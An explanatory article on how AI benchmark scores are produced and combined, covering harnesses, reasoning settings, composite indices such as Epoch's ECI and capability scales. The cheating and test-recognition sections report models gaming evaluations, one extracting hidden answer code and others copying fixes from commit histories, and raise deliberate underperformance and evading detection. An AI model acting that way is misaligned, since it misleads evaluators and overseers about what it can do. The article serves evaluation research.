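The harness can change a score more than a new generation of model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, scored partly on how few actions a player needs compared with humans. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the model's launch day in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six reasoning settings.

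| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The 62.7% score is the one to use for comparing Astra with other models, because they all play through the same interface. The 99.9% score is a better guide for customers who will use OpenAI's memory features. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW made this mistake in its own coverage. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points instead of 92.

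However, a shared interface isn't necessarily neutral. OpenAI had looked into Sol's low score in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the official harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it uses the same settings in its own products, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the explanation.

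The original score was therefore too low as an estimate of what Sol can do in those products, because the elicitation was weak. ARC Prize defends the minimal harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. That is reasonable to test, but it doesn't show what a customer can get out of the model. Comparing results from custom harnesses, however, partly compares the engineers who built them. TNW reports that with a harness Nvidia built, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level.

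Other benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch tests in which changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts a model can matter even more. On a set of science questions, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others. Epoch traced such differences to causes like truncated answers and token limits lower than advertised. The low scores understate what the model can do, though they may accurately reflect what customers of those hosts get.

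Trying several settings and publishing only the best result tends to make a score too high. If six settings are equally good and each run has a typical random error of two points, the best of the six results will be about 2.5 points too high on average. OpenAI's launch post for Astra says its scores are the maximum at any effort level. A tester can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on separate questions, or can publish all the results, as ARC Prize did.

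Scores can also change after they are published. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several figures had changed within hours. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and later to 83%. That tier has 41 private problems, each worth 2.4 points, so the score fell by four problems and then rose by two. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. But it had also raised Sol's published score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5% by using a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

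### Cheating

METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
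|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating runs as failures. This suits a buyer, who can't use a program that merely fools the tests, but it may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting the runs as successes gives credit for work that nobody has seen the model do. Leaving them out gives METR no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

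METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also believes that how often a model cheats depends partly on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. When testers find a loophole, the best correction is to close it and run the task again. If they can't, they can at least publish the score under each scoring rule.

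According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models exploited a simple loophole in SWE-Bench Pro by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the stored records of past changes. Artificial Analysis had dropped the test from its rankings for this reason before OpenAI published its audit.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently, which can make its score too high or too low. While solving the `edit_only` task, GPT-5.2 remarked in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This probably helped, because it encouraged the model to add something the description hadn't requested. A test for dangerous abilities could produce too low a score if a model recognised it and deliberately did badly.

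METR saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in Sol, but did not quantify how much it changed the results. Testers can't correct a score for a bias of unknown size, but they can look for the bias by reading the model's reasoning, provided the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look acceptable. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training. It also warns that if future models show less visible misbehavior, they may only have learned to evade detection, and that outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's systems.

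### Floors and ceilings

On a multiple-choice test, guessing raises the scores of weak models most. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives the standard correction:

k = (s − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

On a test with four options per question, correcting for guessing turns a score of 40% into 20% and a score of 30% into 6.7%. The order stays the same, but the first model's score is now three times the second's instead of a third higher. The correction assumes blind guessing. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, so its corrected score still includes some lucky guesses.

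Tests without a guessing floor can still be too hard. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, and a much weaker model could hardly have scored less. A saturated test also hides differences, but between strong systems. Astra's scores vary by 45 points across reasoning settings on the Standard harness, but by only 3 on the Provider Adapter. Extra reasoning might still be helping there, but the score has almost no room to rise.

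OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes three benchmarks as saturated, with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100%. Such a score is only a lower bound on the difficulty a model can handle. No formula can recover the missing information, so testers need harder tasks. Wrong answer keys can also put the effective ceiling below 100%. At least 114 of the 5,406 MMLU questions that Yue and Vance used have known wrong keys, including those they added to the count, so a perfect test-taker would score about 98%.

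### What to publish with a score

Most of these errors are easier to find if testers publish more than the score. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Testers would report how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He wants companies to do the same for their internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a private coding test without describing its contents.

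A full record also needs the test conditions: the exact model version, the harness, the reasoning setting, the host, the token and money limits, and the number of runs with the rule for choosing among them. If a model cheated, the record should give the number of cheating runs and the score under each way of counting them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends comparing models statistically and analyzing their errors, both of which require at least the number of questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document for Astra omitted this number for its hallucination test. Finally, the record needs a dated list of changes. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thinks it is normal for scores to change just before a launch, but wants companies that revise a score to say what changed about the test.

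Epoch's page for FrontierMath comes fairly close to this standard. It lists the prompt, the tools, the limit of a million tokens per problem and a log of corrections. In October, *The Epoch Brief* announced a wider initiative to audit benchmarks (Stewart, 2026).

Publishing test questions conflicts with the main defence against contamination, because the questions can end up in the next model's training data. But without publishing the questions, testers can still identify each faulty task by number, state the fault and record which models passed it. They can also release a small sample so that outsiders can judge the quality of the rest. Epoch has published twelve of its 338 problems. OpenAI published its findings on both versions of SWE-bench but did not list the tasks it judged broken, so nobody else can recompute the old scores with those tasks excluded.

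## How do composite indices combine many benchmarks into one number?

A list of benchmark scores doesn't give an overall ranking of models, even when every score is sound. The publisher of a composite index has to decide how much each benchmark counts and how to handle models that were tested on different benchmarks. The simplest method is a weighted average. Ratings based on head-to-head comparisons can cover work that has no single right answer, and item response theory can compare models that have few tests in common.

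### Weighted averages

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations for version 5.0.1, grouped into four categories that each count for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Evaluation | Task | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Business projects with many source files | 15 |
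| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs at the command line | 10 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific jobs at the command line | 15 |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Problems with numerical, symbolic or code answers | 10 |
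| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 15 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10 |

The index is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, for a total of 26.0. Giving knowledge work half the weight and splitting the rest equally would raise the total to 30.9. Giving science half the weight instead would lower it to 21.7.

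Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in that field's work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% of the weight to multi-step work with tools and 25% to business knowledge.

A weighted average also treats a percentage point on one test as equal to a percentage point on any other test of the same weight, even though tests are scored differently. On GDP.pdf, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. AutomationBench gives partial credit for the share of objectives completed, but no credit if the model breaks one of the task's safety rules. On AA-Omniscience, 10 of the 15 points depend on accuracy and 5 on avoiding false answers, so a model that declined every question would still get those 5 points.

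A test's influence on the ranking depends on the spread of its scores as well as its published weight. At a weight of 10%, a test on which two models differ by 30 points moves them 3 points apart on the index, while a saturated test on which they differ by 2 points moves them only 0.2 points apart. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA Diamond in September because it was saturated, and gave more weight to private questions.

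Changes like this keep the index useful for comparing current models, but they mean that scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first in August, with a score of 63 on version 4.1.1. A month later, GPT-6 Astra tied for first place (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but its score on a later version of the index is 57. Because the tests had changed, a fair comparison requires both models' scores on the same version. An average also requires a score for every model on every component, so the publisher must run each new test on the old models or leave them out.

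### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

There is no answer key for a consultant's report, but a judge can still say which of two reports is better. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns many such preferences into a strength s for each contestant:

P(A beats B) = s_A/(s_A + s_B)

The Elo system, devised for chess, uses the same relation with ratings R on a logarithmic scale, where s = 10^(R/400):

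P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 200-point rating lead means a 76% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means 91%. Chess federations adjust ratings after each game. AI testers usually fit all the comparisons at once, choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. The formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, so testers also have to set one contestant's rating arbitrarily.

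AA-Briefcase uses ratings of this kind, with the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1000. Artificial Analysis uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges to reduce bias towards any one model family. Each comparison goes to one judge, which picks the submission with the better analysis or the better presentation.

Judges make mistakes, so the ratings come from a variant called Crowd-BT, which includes a parameter η for the judges' quality. In the usual form of that model, if A's work beats B's with probability p, a judge picks A with probability ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p). Suppose η is 0.9 and the judges pick A 74% of the time. Then p is 80%, and A's lead is 241 points instead of the 182 the plain formula would give.

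Because a report can win a comparison and still be poor, Artificial Analysis also checks each submission against pass-or-fail criteria and converts the pass rates into simulated matches that count towards the rating. To include a rating in the weighted average, it subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5's rating of 1000 becomes 25%, and each additional 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the overall index. The company freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model, so models added later don't change the index scores of earlier ones.

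Pairwise ratings usually come with intervals. On one ranking in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 is eleventh with 1676 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is twelfth with 1672, each with an interval of about ±10. On the usual Elo scale, a 4-point lead gives Fable 5.2 a 50.6% chance of winning a comparison between the two. Claude Opus 5 is fifteenth with 1653, and its interval doesn't overlap with Fable 5.2's. But Fable 5.2's 23-point lead still means it would win only about 53% of their comparisons, so a difference can be statistically clear and too small for a user to notice.

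### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It leaves out Elo-style benchmarks because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. The method itself resembles an Elo rating, except that each model's opponent is a benchmark. It comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

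score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, which is its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α_b, determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one task can probably do most of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow slope.

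Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 140, the WeirdML calculation is 0.08 × (140 − 145.4) = −0.432, and σ(−0.432) is 39%.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (%) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (%) |
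|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39 | 24 |
| 145 | 49 | 48 |
| 150 | 59 | 72 |

(Epoch prints 25% for ARC-AGI at an ECI of 140. The small difference comes from rounding the slope.) A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, but over only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating similar models near 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

The fit estimates how hard the benchmarks are from the scores of models tested on more than one of them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 73% on the older one and 27% on the newer. The model is then 10 points above the older benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the newer one's, so the newer benchmark is 20 points harder. If another model was tested only on the newer benchmark and scored 50%, it is 10 points more capable than the first model, and its expected score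 on the older benchmark is 88%. Real scores aren't this consistent, so a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any expected score, because each difference C − D stays the same. Neither does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose a position and a unit for the scale, as the Celsius scale did using the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It chose these anchors for convenience and says it may revisit them as it adds models and benchmarks.

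### Where the intervals come from

The present version of the ECI is Bayesian, which means that it estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best fit. It first needs an assumption about how far scores stray from the formula. If μ is the expected score, Epoch AI takes the standard deviation to be:

standard deviation = 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b, estimated separately for each benchmark, is the noise on benchmark b when the expected score is 50%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the noise falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. A beta distribution, which allows only values between 0 and 1, then gives the probability of each observed score.

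The program draws complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, favoring sets that explain the scores well. A standard run keeps 4,000 sets. Epoch rescales each set so that the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. A model's ECI is the mean of its 4,000 rescaled values, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values. The anchors have no interval because their values are the same in every rescaled set.

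The intervals account for noisy and missing scores, but not for contamination that raised a model's scores across many benchmarks, or for the possibility that one number poorly describes what a model can do.

### How well one number fits

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, fitted the same formula by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. On average, the formula accounted for 71% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is a good fit for such a simple model, but it doesn't test forecasting, because the parameters were fitted to the same scores.

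The differences between actual and predicted scores, called residuals, are not all random. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. The paper calls this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. Google DeepMind funded the study and employs two of its five authors, but the code is public, so anyone can check the pattern. A customer choosing a model for coding would do better to look at coding scores than at the ECI.

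### Choices that change the result

Epoch doesn't set weights by hand, but some benchmarks still count for more than others. For a model with a capability of about 145, which is near the midpoint of both benchmarks, an extra ECI point adds 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. If both scores have noise of 10 percentage points, a single WeirdML score gives the model's capability to within about 5 ECI points, and a single ARC-AGI score to within about 2. A statistical fit therefore gives the ARC-AGI score nearly seven times the weight.

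People still choose which benchmarks go into an index. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Ho and colleagues thought their set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They also pointed out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the split adds no new questions. Adding a fourth mathematics test to an index that already has three has a similar effect. In the comments on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the post's author planned to let users pick their own subset of benchmarks and see how the results change.

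An index must also choose which of a model's settings to count. Aigazine, a news site, reports that Epoch AI used to score each configuration of a model separately and now takes the strongest result across all settings. In Epoch's older data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a 32,000-token budget for it. That difference equals about four months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. The best result is a reasonable estimate of what a model can do regardless of cost, but it favours models that testers ran at many settings. Settings also matter in a weighted average such as the Artificial Analysis index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at its maximum effort and 43 at its lowest.

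Some scores come from the developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index makes the gap between open-weight and proprietary models look smaller than it is.

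Missing scores make the estimates less certain. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores fall between 10% and 90%, but the estimate can still be imprecise. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Its scores evidently rule out a much lower ECI but not a much higher one. The upper end is as high as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out eight months later.

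The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate while models score close to zero on it. Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 scores 2% on a new test. The test's difficulty is about 169 if the slope is 0.2, and about 189 if the slope is 0.1. A weaker model with an ECI of 140 would score 0.3% in the first case and 0.7% in the second, a difference too small to measure on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues thought that their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The first model to do well on such a test may then get an ECI that is too high until more scores arrive. Since Epoch fits all the data together, those scores can also slightly change the ECI of models that nobody has retested.

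According to the unofficial notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced an internal version of the index with its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets of data are only weakly linked. Scores from Anthropic's version therefore can't be compared directly with public ECI scores, even though both use the same formula.

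### Can the index separate the leaders?

These are Epoch AI's estimates for the four highest-scoring models released by the end of July 2026, with Kimi K3 added here for comparison. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, too late to be included.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
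| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |

The top four models are within 1.4 points of each other, while each interval is about 6 points wide. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the probability that Fable 5 is really ahead of Sol is about 70%, which is too low to call either the better model. The same calculation gives about 98% for Fable 5 against Kimi K3, even though their intervals overlap slightly, so overlapping intervals alone don't show that two models are equally good.

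The errors in the five models' scores are probably correlated. All five models are above GPT-5, the upper anchor, so anything that stretches that end of the scale raises all their scores together. The difference between two of them may be more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Epoch could settle this by publishing the share of its existing 4,000 sets in which one model scores higher than the other.

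## Do distances on a capability scale mean anything?

You can know the probability that one model is ahead of another without knowing how far ahead it is. An ordinal scale is enough to claim that model A ranks above model B. To claim that A's lead over B has doubled since last year, or that AI progress is speeding up, you need at least an interval scale.

### One trend on three axes

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a formula for converting its capability scores into METR's time horizons. On the paper's scale, which Epoch later renumbered for the ECI, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With C for capability and the horizon in minutes, the fitted relation is:

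horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The paper estimates that frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year. That gain multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. The table shows an imaginary developer that starts at GPT-4's level and improves at this rate. The last column gives its models' expected scores on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2.

| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Benchmark score (%) |
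|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 50 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 75 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 90 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 96 |

Progress looks steady in the capability column, very fast in the horizon column and slow in the score column. All three columns rank the models in the same order because each is an order-preserving transformation of the others, but such a transformation can change every growth rate.

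The choice of scale can also change the size of a lead. Suppose a rival follows the same path one year behind. Between year 1 and year 2, the developer's lead stays at 0.55 on a scale of capability units, but it grows from 25 minutes to more than three hours on a second scale and shrinks from 25 percentage points to 15 on a third. The rival is still one year behind on all three. A lead is therefore safer to quote in calendar time than in points, as long as the rival has reached the leader's earlier level, so that the date is known.

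For many purposes, the order of the scores is enough. A researcher comparing two training methods mainly needs to know which works better, and a test with distorted scores can still show this if the distortion affects both methods alike. This may partly explain how flawed benchmarks could still drive progress. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied that question and considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

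### How good is the conversion?

To fit the formula, the team used a random sample of about 60% of the models with published METR horizons and kept the rest for validation. The fit between capability and the logarithm of the horizon had an R² of 0.85. Most single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, meaning that guessing the average every time would have been more accurate. Six benchmarks beat the composite score, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, about half as many as the composite had.

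A random split tests the formula on models from the same period as those used to fit it, so it doesn't show that the formula will hold for later models. Capability and horizons also both rose over that period, so they would correlate even if they had little else in common.

The formula also magnifies errors. The 95% interval for annual progress runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units, so the horizon could be growing anywhere from 5-fold to 12-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates to a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of nearly 12, but they are only about 0.66 units apart on the capability scale, a little more than a year's progress.

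The good fit also has a technical reason. METR estimates a model's chance of completing a task from the difference between the logarithm of the model's horizon and the logarithm of the time a human needs. It uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as the ECI, with log horizon in place of capability and log task time in place of difficulty, so it isn't surprising that ECI-style scores line up with the logarithm of the horizon. The fit is evidence that the two methods space models similarly, but it can't settle whether "capability" should mean the horizon or its logarithm.

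### The dispute over the vertical axis

Some critics conclude that there is no good vertical axis for graphing AI capability. They argue that a test score has to track the ability being tested, and that the ability has to match what people care about. When either link is loose, scores usually still rank systems in the right order, but the gaps between scores don't reliably show how far apart the systems are.

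Time horizons have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful as ratios of working time, but the critics object to treating them as ratios of capability. METR estimated the 50% horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The critics suggest that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what most of us mean by capability.

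One objection to the ECI is that its distances depend on the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores. On the standard S-curve, raising a score from 88% to 95% takes about as much extra capability as raising it from 27% to 50%. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it takes less than a third as much. This kind of line fits the benchmark data about as well as the S-curve. The choice of curve affects the gap between two neighbouring models more than it affects the broad trend over several years.

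One reply compares time horizons to Bradley–Terry strengths, which have meaningful ratios. A contestant with zero strength never wins, and doubling a contestant's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. Time horizons vary by a factor of thousands, and taking their logarithms, as Elo ratings do with strengths, turns them into a straight line that is easy to extend.

That is a good reason to plot horizons on a logarithmic axis, but it doesn't show which version is proportional to capability. Bradley–Terry strengths work well for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning. Even in chess, a program that never loses to a human has unlimited strength against humans, which is an odd way to describe how good it is. Being good at mathematics is less closely tied to having good odds on a set of mathematics questions. Even if odds did measure capability, an ECI point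 wouldn't correspond to a fixed change in them. With the slopes given earlier, one extra point multiplies the odds of success by 1.08 on WeirdML and by 1.23 on ARC-AGI.

Another reply is that the exact shape of the curve often doesn't matter. If every relevant measure is improving quickly, a planner may not need to know which axis is right. Some commenters suggested prose style as a possible exception, since models have improved on things that are easy to measure, such as grammar and vocabulary, without obviously writing better. Others discussed the comparison with temperature, which became a proper scale only after physicists had a theory of heat. You can't tell from even a perfect thermometer reading of 99 °C that the next degree will boil the water, so equal steps on a good capability scale could still have very unequal consequences.

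The critics have a strong case against saying a system is "twice as capable", but a much weaker one against saying "the horizon on METR's tasks doubled", which is a claim about particular tasks that further testing can confirm or refute.

### Has progress accelerated since 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the claim on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. The team tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They fitted each to the early data, checked its predictions mainly over the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process.

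On the first three measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before answering) and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best.

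Epoch AI took the logarithm of the horizon first, so a horizon that doubles every seven months counts as steady progress. Only growth faster than exponential counts as acceleration. If the team had used plain minutes, any steady doubling would have counted as acceleration.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar change in its own capability scores. Around April 2024, the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. According to the conversion formula, the horizon went from growing 3.7-fold a year to growing 12.7-fold. The paper's test for acceleration requires the rate to double, so the real data narrowly missed the threshold. The test isn't very reliable: on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

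Acceleration in a single rising series could always come from the choice of scale, because some order-preserving transformation will straighten any rising curve. The difference in rates of improvement between reasoning models and other models is harder to attribute to the scale. At any level that both groups pass through, stretching the scale multiplies both rates by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. This argument applies only where the two groups overlap, and the best reasoning models have reached levels that no other model has.

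A change in the mix of tests is a more serious problem. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. The critics of capability axes calculate that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. If those benchmarks favour the skills that reasoning models were trained for, the index could rise faster without a matching gain in other skills. METR's task suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the critics place the bend in the time-horizon trend close to where the two sets meet. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore be distorted in the same way, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

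WeirdML V2 used one kind of test throughout and shows no acceleration, as this explanation would predict. Epoch AI offers another explanation, that the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. It warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The evidence for acceleration is fairly good in those two subjects but much weaker for AI capability in general.

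### A price index that depends on distances

Money has equal units, and the critics regard economic figures as the least bad summary of AI progress. But prices are hard to interpret without adjusting for product quality, which again requires capability scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a quality-adjusted price index from 21,024 posted prices for using AI models. It estimates capability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a method similar to the ECI's.

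Statistical agencies usually track software prices by following the same product over time. This matched-model method misses most of the improvement in AI, because quality tends to arrive in new models sold at roughly the old price. Zhu instead fits a regression:

log p = α + βC + δ

Here p is the price per token, C is the model's capability and δ is a separate constant for each month. The coefficient β measures how much price rises with capability, and changes in δ show how prices move at constant capability. If a new model replaces an old one at the same price and is half a unit more capable, the quality-adjusted price falls by 0.5 log points (39%) when β is 1, but by only 0.24 log points (21%) when β is 0.48.

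From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, while the matched-model index fell by 0.07, or about 7%. The 95% interval for the quality-adjusted rate is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89, and two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the fall. The first version of the paper gave a rate of 0.73. Zhu then removed August 2026 after finding that its prices came from a different source, which had produced an artificial drop.

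Zhu also checked the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale, looking for cases where models from different years scored differently despite having the same estimated capability. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test showed this pattern. Contamination could cause it, but so could other differences between generations of models. A more direct test would compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but for seven of the ten benchmarks, the data include almost no models released before publication.

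Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (the old and new orders have a correlation of 0.998), but it slowed the fall in the price index by 0.49 log points a year in the first version of the paper. The revised version gives three main estimates of the slowdown, which differ in how they treat errors in the capability scores. The slowdown is 0.51 if the scores are taken as exact and 0.40 with a standard correction for error. It is 0.17 under the method Zhu had specified in advance, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so the removal may have had no effect.

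Zhu's estimates still show how such an effect can arise. When Zhu treats the scores as exact, removing the six benchmarks cuts the typical β from 1.00 to 0.48 (per standard deviation of capability), so the same improvement in quality counts for about half as much. The removal changed the relative distances between models but barely changed their order. Changing only the unit of capability couldn't make an improvement count for less, because β would change to compensate.

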